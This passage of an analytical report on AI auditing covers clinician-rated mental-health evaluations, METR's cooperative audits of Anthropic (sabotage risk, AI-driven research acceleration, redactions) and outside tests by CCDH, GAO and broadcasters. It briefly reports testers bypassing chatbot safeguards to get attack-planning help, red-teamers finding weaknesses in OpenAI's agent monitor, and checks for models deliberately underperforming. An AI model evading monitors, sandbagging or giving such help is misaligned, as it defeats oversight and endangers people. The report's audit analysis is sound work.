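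| Subject | Fall in poor answers since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use since the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% and 97% | About 80% |

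The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable 71–77% of the time. How strong that agreement is depends on how many answers they rejected. If they rejected half, two people labelling at random would agree 50% of the time, and 74% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they rejected only a fifth, random labels would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be much weaker. OpenAI's announcement does not report the rejection rate or whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer, which could have influenced their ratings.

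#### What the results mean for real users

OpenAI deliberately chose prompts likely to make the model fail, so neither the clinicians' ratings nor the automated tests measure how often ChatGPT gives real people a poor answer. OpenAI itself warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Hard cases are useful for comparing two models, but a percentage fall is difficult to interpret without the starting rate. A 39% fall could mean going from 50 poor answers in 100 to about 30, or from five to about three.

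Estimates from real use are more relevant, but they depend on software finding rare conversations among a huge number of others. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all of those messages but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms for every message it flagged correctly.

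OpenAI acknowledges false alarms but does not publish its detector's error rates. Missed cases may matter more, because the estimate leaves out people who hint at suicide too indirectly for the detector to pick up, and the chatbot may well miss those hints too. OpenAI has also worked on recognising risk that becomes clear only from signs spread across several messages.

These figures don't measure what happened to the users afterwards. As with AI Consult in Kenya, better advice may not lead to better health. A reply that satisfies a psychiatrist could still make someone in despair feel brushed off. People who have been through such a crisis would be well placed to notice that, but the programme OpenAI describes relied on clinicians.

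All three measures improved for all three subjects, so the new model probably gives better answers by OpenAI's standard. But OpenAI set that standard, ran the tests and chose what to publish. Outsiders can check some of the product's behaviour, as testers with teenage accounts have done, though they can't check the estimates from private conversations.

### The level at which people should take part

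Suresh and colleagues argue that participation works better in a particular field or product than in a general-purpose model. They describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much power the people affected can have over a model meant for almost everything. Companies have little incentive to share control, and local knowledge is less useful when the rules must apply everywhere. By this standard, voting on a chatbot's rules is mostly consultation, because the voters have no say in whether the company builds the model, what data it uses or where it sells the result.

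They therefore propose two layers above the model. The "subfloor" consists of data, tools and rules that a whole field shares, and a nonprofit, union or local government might own it. The "surface" is the individual product. In a hypothetical example, clinics want software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients. Patient organisations collect recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and list the risks to test for. Staff and patients at each clinic then decide whether they want the software. Dividing the work this way means that the organisers know whom to invite and no clinic has to do everything itself.

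The proposal fits the evidence from smaller projects, where claimants and clinicians could point to specific faults. But it needs organisations with the money and skill to maintain the shared layer. Suresh and colleagues illustrate the proposal with invented cases and do not test it.

The main counterargument is that a model's defaults reach every product built on it unless someone changes them. Suresh and colleagues accept much of this, noting that errors in a general-purpose model can recur across its uses and that an adapted model inherits the original's biases. They want participation at the model level to continue but consider it insufficient on its own.

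Some people also use the general product directly. Someone who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die gets the model's default reply, not one from a tool that a patient organisation has adapted, so that default matters a great deal. The clinicians' work suggests that the two levels can be combined, because specialists in one field helped to change a general-purpose model. Patient organisations could contribute to the same guides and ratings.

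The choice of level also depends on which rules a product can change. OpenAI lets developers and users override defaults, such as tone, but not hard rules. A clinic can instruct the model to be less formal, but if its patients object to a hard rule, the clinic has to persuade OpenAI to change it or find another model.

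## Audits carried out with the provider's cooperation

Only OpenAI judged how often ChatGPT mishandles real conversations about suicide. In a cooperative audit, by contrast, the provider gives an outside organisation access to some of its private records, staff and unreleased models, and that organisation publishes its own judgement. The auditor can learn things the public can't, but the provider controls the access and usually has some say over the report.

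### From agreement to follow-up

The auditor and the provider first agree on what the auditor will check. This may be a specific claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, or compliance with a standard, such as the provider's own safety policy. They also agree on which versions of the model the auditor can use, which documents and staff it can consult, who pays, and who may remove material from the report. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually set these terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

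The auditor then runs tests or reviews the company's evidence, and discusses a draft with the company. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done several such reviews for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what the public version left out.

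Follow-up is easier to judge when the auditor records changes. Anthropic issued two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed both and explained in an appendix how its reviews differed.

### Confirming, testing independently and adding expertise

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, divides outside assessments into three kinds, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

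Confirmation means checking the provider's own assessment. The assessor may rerun some of the tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. This can expose mistakes in the original tests, but the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The assessor can also review the method without rerunning tests, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. In a broader review, the assessor examines how the provider reasoned from its test results to its decision to release the model.

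In robustness work, assessors choose their own methods to test whether a safety claim still holds. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside organisations tested its ability to work alone for long periods, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave them early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which helped them look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. In another project, listed in METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

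Supplementation adds knowledge or staff that the provider lacks. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biology scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request. The specialists scored how helpful the answers would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice. OpenAI considered their judgements when deciding to release both.

#### The review of OpenAI's open-weight models

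OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. After release, OpenAI would not be able to recall them or stop people from removing their safeguards. It therefore trained its own copies to be as dangerous as possible, to find out whether a malicious person could bring them up to the level its safety policy calls "High" in areas such as biology or hacking.

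Few organisations outside the largest AI companies have the equipment and skills for such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method rather than repeat them. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of test runs and details of the retraining, and the assessors recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the final experiments in response and published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with its reasons for declining the others. METR, one of the assessors, later published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response.

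Publishing the declined recommendations lets other experts judge whether the reasons for declining them were good, and METR's summary gives them a second account to compare. The review also took place before the results were final, so it could still change the experiments. But, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a review of methods cannot catch errors that only show up when someone runs the tests. If a mistake in OpenAI's retraining had left its copies weaker than they should have been, the assessors might not have noticed.

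### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

An AAL-1 audit covers a particular product or model over a limited period. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of what it tested. An AAL-2 audit requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also examines risks across the company, including in how it makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft and uses them internally before release.

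AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to assume even less and to examine the full range of relevant products, practices and risks. At AAL-4 the work is continuous, and the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Ruling out deception would take more than interviews and documents, because a dishonest company could coach its staff or show the auditor a different model from the one it runs.

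In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for advanced AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its own review practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

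Higher levels also cost more, so a company with a modest product may have no good reason to pay for them. A continuous audit would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated checks of things that change quickly, such as how a model responds to its customers' software. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

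Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build their successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Outsiders cannot measure this well from released products because much of the evidence concerns unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on some of that evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees, examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems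 or unreleased models, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out.

This was more than an AAL-1 audit usually offers, and its focus on the whole company resembles AAL-2. It was still far from AAL-4 because METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

#### The estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

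The published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, since other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

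METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found nothing likely to stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

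The results may not apply to all of Anthropic's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software can grade. Choosing which research idea to pursue is harder to grade and may have sped up less.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

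Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, but they still cannot check the reasoning. That matters because METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of it. Another group of experts might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks but accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get the report. He thinks the US Congress should ask to see the full version. Legislators could then check the conclusion without giving Anthropic's competitors the details.

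#### The dispute over the August report

In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have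 been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one of its models meets the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the August report would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, while a reader of the private version would have thought it might be on either side.

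In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, went further and thought Anthropic had already met the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

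Anthropic did not go that far. In its S-1 that week, a document companies file before selling shares to the public, it told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. METR could show that the August report was misleading only because Anthropic had let it read both versions.

### Who pays and who approves the report

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors payment or credit for using its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, which it says is to check for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

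The contract excerpts OpenAI has published give it broader powers than that. An assessor needs written approval before publishing, and the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work with them, and the terms of the contract. An assessor who found a serious fault in a version OpenAI never released would therefore need permission to describe it. One more lenient excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial results from publicly available versions without approval.

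#### Why this may compromise an audit

Even when an assessor's fee does not depend on the result, the hope of another contract can affect their judgement, because harsh findings could make another invitation less likely. The public also sees only the reports that OpenAI approved, and cannot tell whether OpenAI refused others or whether assessors left out criticism they expected it to reject.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

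#### Why companies want some control

If their secrets were not protected, companies would have little reason to admit auditors except where a law requires it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter audits, agree that companies should keep many details confidential. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

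A report can be redacted without being weakened. Sato, answering questions about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed the redacted material, which included longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an assessor with privileged access can still publish findings the company would not welcome.

These arguments justify letting a company remove specific secrets, but not giving it a general right to approve the report, and they have little bearing on who should pay. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to narrower terms when it gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the researchers' publications. It can require redactions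 only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The model architecture category could still cover a lot of useful evidence, but a company that redacted too much would risk public criticism from its own auditor.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. METR relies on donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which few other assessors could match. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could pay for many more evaluators, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers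 trusting the products. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

### Auditing a model and auditing a product

A hospital choosing a medical assistant built on Claude would learn nothing about the assistant from METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. An audit of the model's medical answers would help more, but it would not cover the assistant's own instructions, patient records and connections to other software. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one part in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole.

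Small errors can build up as a product moves from one step to the next. Suppose the assistant takes 20 steps to prepare a discharge plan and an audit found the model correct 99% of the time on individual steps. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole plan will be right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An early mistake, such as reading the wrong patient's allergy list, could also make every later step wrong, even if the model reasons correctly from that list. A product can also be more reliable than its model if software checks doses or a pharmacist reviews the plan. Auditors who test only the model can't tell which of these cases applies.

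The auditor may also have access to the wrong company. To trace the faulty Spanish translations in the hypothetical benefits chatbot, an auditor would need cooperation from the software company that built the chatbot, and perhaps from the city, rather than from the model's developer.

Auditing only finished products would miss the harm a model can cause inside the company that developed it without ever becoming part of a product, such as damage to the company's own systems. It would also be wasteful, because every hospital and city would have to search separately for faults in a model they share.

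If the model auditor states which instructions, tools and safeguards were in place during the tests, the product auditor can concentrate on what the deployer or software company has changed. If the developer later replaces the model, the product needs testing again, even if the hospital has not changed any settings.

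## Audits carried out without the provider's cooperation

METR could compare Anthropic's private risk report with the public one only because Anthropic had shown it both. An outsider with an account can usually test a public product without the provider's permission. The provider can't choose the questions or hold back the auditor's report, but the auditor sees little more than an ordinary customer does.

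### How outsiders test a public product

Auditors often start by creating a test account that presents them as a particular kind of user. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, describes how it invented a 13-year-old girl from Dublin called Mimi to test how OpenAI handles complaints in the EU. In September 2025, researchers made the account appear to be in Ireland and kept all the default settings, except that they stopped OpenAI from training on the conversations so that the harmful answers they provoked would not end up in a later model. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports they sent through its form. Posing as a child may break a provider's terms of use, and testers have little legal protection if the provider objects.

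The auditors then ask the product a fixed list of questions, preferably several times each because the answers vary. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers posed as three 13-year-olds in recorded conversations with ChatGPT, using 20 prompts for each. They also collected 1,200 answers to these 60 prompts and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. If the 1,200 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But if ChatGPT tends to answer the same prompt in the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 60, and the margin is about 13 points.

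The researchers collected those 1,200 answers through OpenAI's programming interface, which developers use to build the model into their own software. The 53% figure therefore applies to the model without the protections of a teenager's account. An auditor who wants to know what a child would see has to use the app or website, which is slower.

People usually score the answers against written criteria. If two people score the same answers separately, readers can see how much the result depends on who did the scoring.

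Results are easier to interpret when several products are asked the same questions. In an investigation published in March 2026, CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts for two supposed 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026), eight of the ten helped the users plan violence, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so in almost every exchange. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found an even wider range, from under 2% harmful answers to about two-thirds. Its researchers left out one of the worst harms, the sexual exploitation of children, because of the material's legal status.

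### What testers cannot see

When a chatbot refuses a request, outside auditors can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. They also can't see the provider's logs, which might show that staff had already flagged the account or that thousands of real users had received the same bad answer. Outside auditors can therefore establish that a product failed, but they can seldom identify which part needs repair.

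The product may also change during the test. In one audit of ChatGPT, a tester played a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a request to choose between two responses, as feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT". OpenAI was apparently trying out a new version in the conversation the auditors were scoring.

Providers often reply that they have improved the product since the test. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates technology for families, worked with a Stanford laboratory and found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. Meta replied that the test came before "important updates", according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. That may be true, but a provider can say it about almost any audit because weeks or months pass between testing and publication. The reply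 would be more convincing if the provider reran the auditor's questions on the new version and published the answers.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that it turns on for users it believes are 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it repeated the prompts after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

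Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It performed worst at getting help for a teenager in crisis.

#### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to get an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. The testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account and held conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Posing as teenagers, they talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in every conversation, but no parent got an alert.

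The institute received four alerts in its other tests, all on accounts with a longer history of sensitive conversations. The two sent before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first disclosure, and the two sent after it arrived within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on the account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI disputed this, saying that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, as Fried reports in *Not safe for kids* (2026). The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

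If six accounts had been linked for long enough, a system that alerted parents in 39% of such cases would still miss all six about one time in 20, so the test could not rule out a rate that high. That rate would be poor for explicit talk of suicide, but it would mean that the system sent some alerts.

The test also cannot show that an account's history triggers alerts. The accounts that produced alerts were paid and had probably been linked for longer, while the new accounts were free. To separate these explanations, the testers could link a set of otherwise identical accounts, some new and some with weeks of ordinary homework questions, wait a day, and have the same conversation on each.

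Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, the audit found a problem, because a parent who linked an account in the evening might reasonably have expected alerts that night. OpenAI has since added the waiting time to its help page.

#### Referrals in a crisis

Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists had marked 201 of 390 mental health prompts as needing a referral to outside help. The testers counted what ChatGPT offered in reply:

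| What the answer offered | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about one referral in four, only slightly more than before. With 201 prompts, the difference between two such percentages has a margin of error of about nine points if the answers are independent. The fall in hotline referrals is therefore probably real, but the three-point fall in referrals of any kind could easily be due to chance. Averages also hide large differences between subjects. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

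The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. It also did not measure how often its scorers agreed.

OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotlines displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both claims could be true, because the total would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them asked about drugs, even if ChatGPT became less likely to suggest a hotline to someone with depression. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of conversations needing a referral that got one, because only OpenAI has the records.

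#### Faults and design choices

Some of the disagreement is about what the product is supposed to do. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT gives hints instead of answers, but a teenager can leave this mode by deleting one word from the message box. The institute counted that as a failure, while OpenAI said it had made Study Hours flexible on purpose after consulting education experts and teenagers. Its help page accurately describes the feature as a choice of how new chats start, but many parents would expect more from a control they had set.

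Another test was too short to show whether ChatGPT would move a young teenager to its teen version. Testers registered as 19-year-olds, then behaved like much younger teenagers for seven days and even said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved them, but OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks. Outsiders can't know how long to wait unless the provider publishes that limit. Still, two weeks is a long time to leave a child out of the teen version after she has given her age.

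KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. That could give it a reason to be lenient, though its report was harsh. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the rating.

### What a failure rate means when the questions are meant to cause failure

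In November 2026, CCDH published another test of ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*, with much worse results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of answers to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple bypasses. Some recommended ways to self-harm, and ChatGPT almost never alerted parents. The article includes no reply from OpenAI and does not give the number of questions or CCDH's definition of harm.

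The two groups agree about the alerts but seem to disagree about whether ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous instructions. They may have asked different questions or defined harm differently, or one may have pushed harder after a refusal. Without CCDH's prompts and the answers it received, it is impossible to tell which explains the difference.

The choice of questions alone can change a percentage a lot. An audit's overall failure rate is a weighted average:

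overall rate = sum over all types of question of (share of questions of that type × failure rate for that type).

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 50% of hard questions and 10% of milder ones. If 30% of an audit's questions are hard, the audit reports 22% harmful answers. If 70% are hard, it reports 38% for the same chatbot. Neither figure measures how often a child gets a harmful answer, since most children ask about other things.

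The results also depend on the number of attempts per question. If each attempt has a 41% chance of getting a harmful answer and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in three attempts is 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. Counting a question as failed if any of three attempts got a harmful answer would therefore give a figure close to 82% even if the bypasses had no effect. If CCDH instead scored one answer per question both times, the increase from 41% to 82% is strong evidence that the safeguards are easy to get round.

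Comparisons that use the same questions and scoring are more reliable than the percentages themselves. For a harm as serious as suicide, even one bad answer to a plausible question is worth fixing.

### Covert tests by a government auditor

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines government programmes for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Experts helped them choose two scenarios, an attack on people and an attack on the electricity grid. The staff assigned the chatbots to the scenarios at random.

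All four chatbots tested produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The safeguards reacted every time, for instance by refusing, but the testers got past them with well-known methods. GAO then checked the results through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Few private groups could run such checks, which are useful because a chatbot can produce a plan that sounds convincing but would never work.

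GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It says the danger is speed, because the chatbots assembled in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months. But the summary does not mention a comparison group that used only a search engine, which would be the most direct way to measure the time saved.

GAO tested each chatbot with one scenario, so the test shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. It also cannot rank the products, which GAO identifies by letter instead of name in the results. The companies generally replied that they would keep improving safety. GAO released the report on 18 November, about half a year after the tests, and the companies could have changed their safeguards in that time.

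### How assistants answer questions about the news

Auditors can also ask questions that people really ask. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Journalists scored about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact.

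They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, with serious cases in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. In one case, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope after he had died. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

These figures are closer to ordinary use than those from CCDH or GAO because the journalists were not trying to get round any safeguards. They still do not describe the average news question. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users do not do, and the broadcasters lifted technical blocks that normally stop some assistants from accessing it. Broadcasters also compete with the assistants for audiences, which gives them a reason to judge sourcing strictly.

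Reuters noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier said they were trying to solve the problem of invented information. In the BBC's own part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a smaller BBC study published that February. The companies had released new models in the meantime, and the comparison does not show that the first study caused the improvement.

### Whether public audits change products

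*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results before publication, then named the companies publicly.

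Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | First audit, 2017 | Follow-up, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

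All three companies named in the first audit improved within about 15 months, mostly for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. The audit likely played a part. A general advance in face analysis would probably have reached Amazon and Kairos too, which the audit had not named, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were still higher than those of any named company.

But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the study can't show that the named companies improved more than those two did. Amazon might have started at 50%. The companies may also have differed in other ways, since Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose randomly which ones to name. A fairer test would measure all five at the start, publish the results for a random few, and then measure all five again.

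The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so they could have made their software more accurate on portraits of politicians without improving it as much on badly lit pictures from a security camera. Amazon objected that the follow-up had tested an outdated version of its software and had not tested face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person.

A lower error rate does not settle whether software should label people's gender at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender-labelling feature.

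### Audits by ordinary users

Buolamwini began this work after face-detection software failed to find her own face. Users often notice faults that the designers missed, because those faults affect people like them, but they may struggle to describe them in a way the company can use. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *WeAudit* to help users notice and describe such faults. They first asked users and people who work on AI products what they needed, then built a website and tried it with users for three weeks.

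The website lets people compare pictures that an image generator makes from two different prompts. Someone who compares pictures of a doctor with pictures of a nurse may notice that nearly all the doctors are men and nearly all the nurses are women, which she might miss if she saw only the doctors. Participants could also look at other people's examples and discuss their own. They drew on their experience to recognise stereotypes that an outsider might not have seen as harmful.

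Deng and colleagues then showed the results to people who work on generative AI in industry. To act on a complaint that the pictures were "biased", these practitioners needed the prompts and the pictures, an explanation of who might be harmed and how, and some idea of whether other users saw the same problem. Knowing a user's background could help them interpret that user's report, but users would then have to give personal details to a company they may not trust.

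Seeing other people's examples makes the number of reports harder to interpret. If 50 people report the same stereotype after reading one post about it, a company learns that they agree it is a problem, but not how many would have noticed it on their own. The website could collect each person's first impressions before showing anyone else's. The study also ended with the interviews, so it shows that industry staff found such reports useful, but not whether the reports led to any fixes.

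## Laws and agreements that require outside audits

A provider can keep its private records from an auditor unless a law requires it to share them. The drafters of such a law have to decide which companies need an audit, what standard the auditor should apply, and who licenses and pays the auditor. They also have to decide how much of the audit the public can see and what happens after a bad result.

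### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that scores or recommends people for jobs and promotions. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

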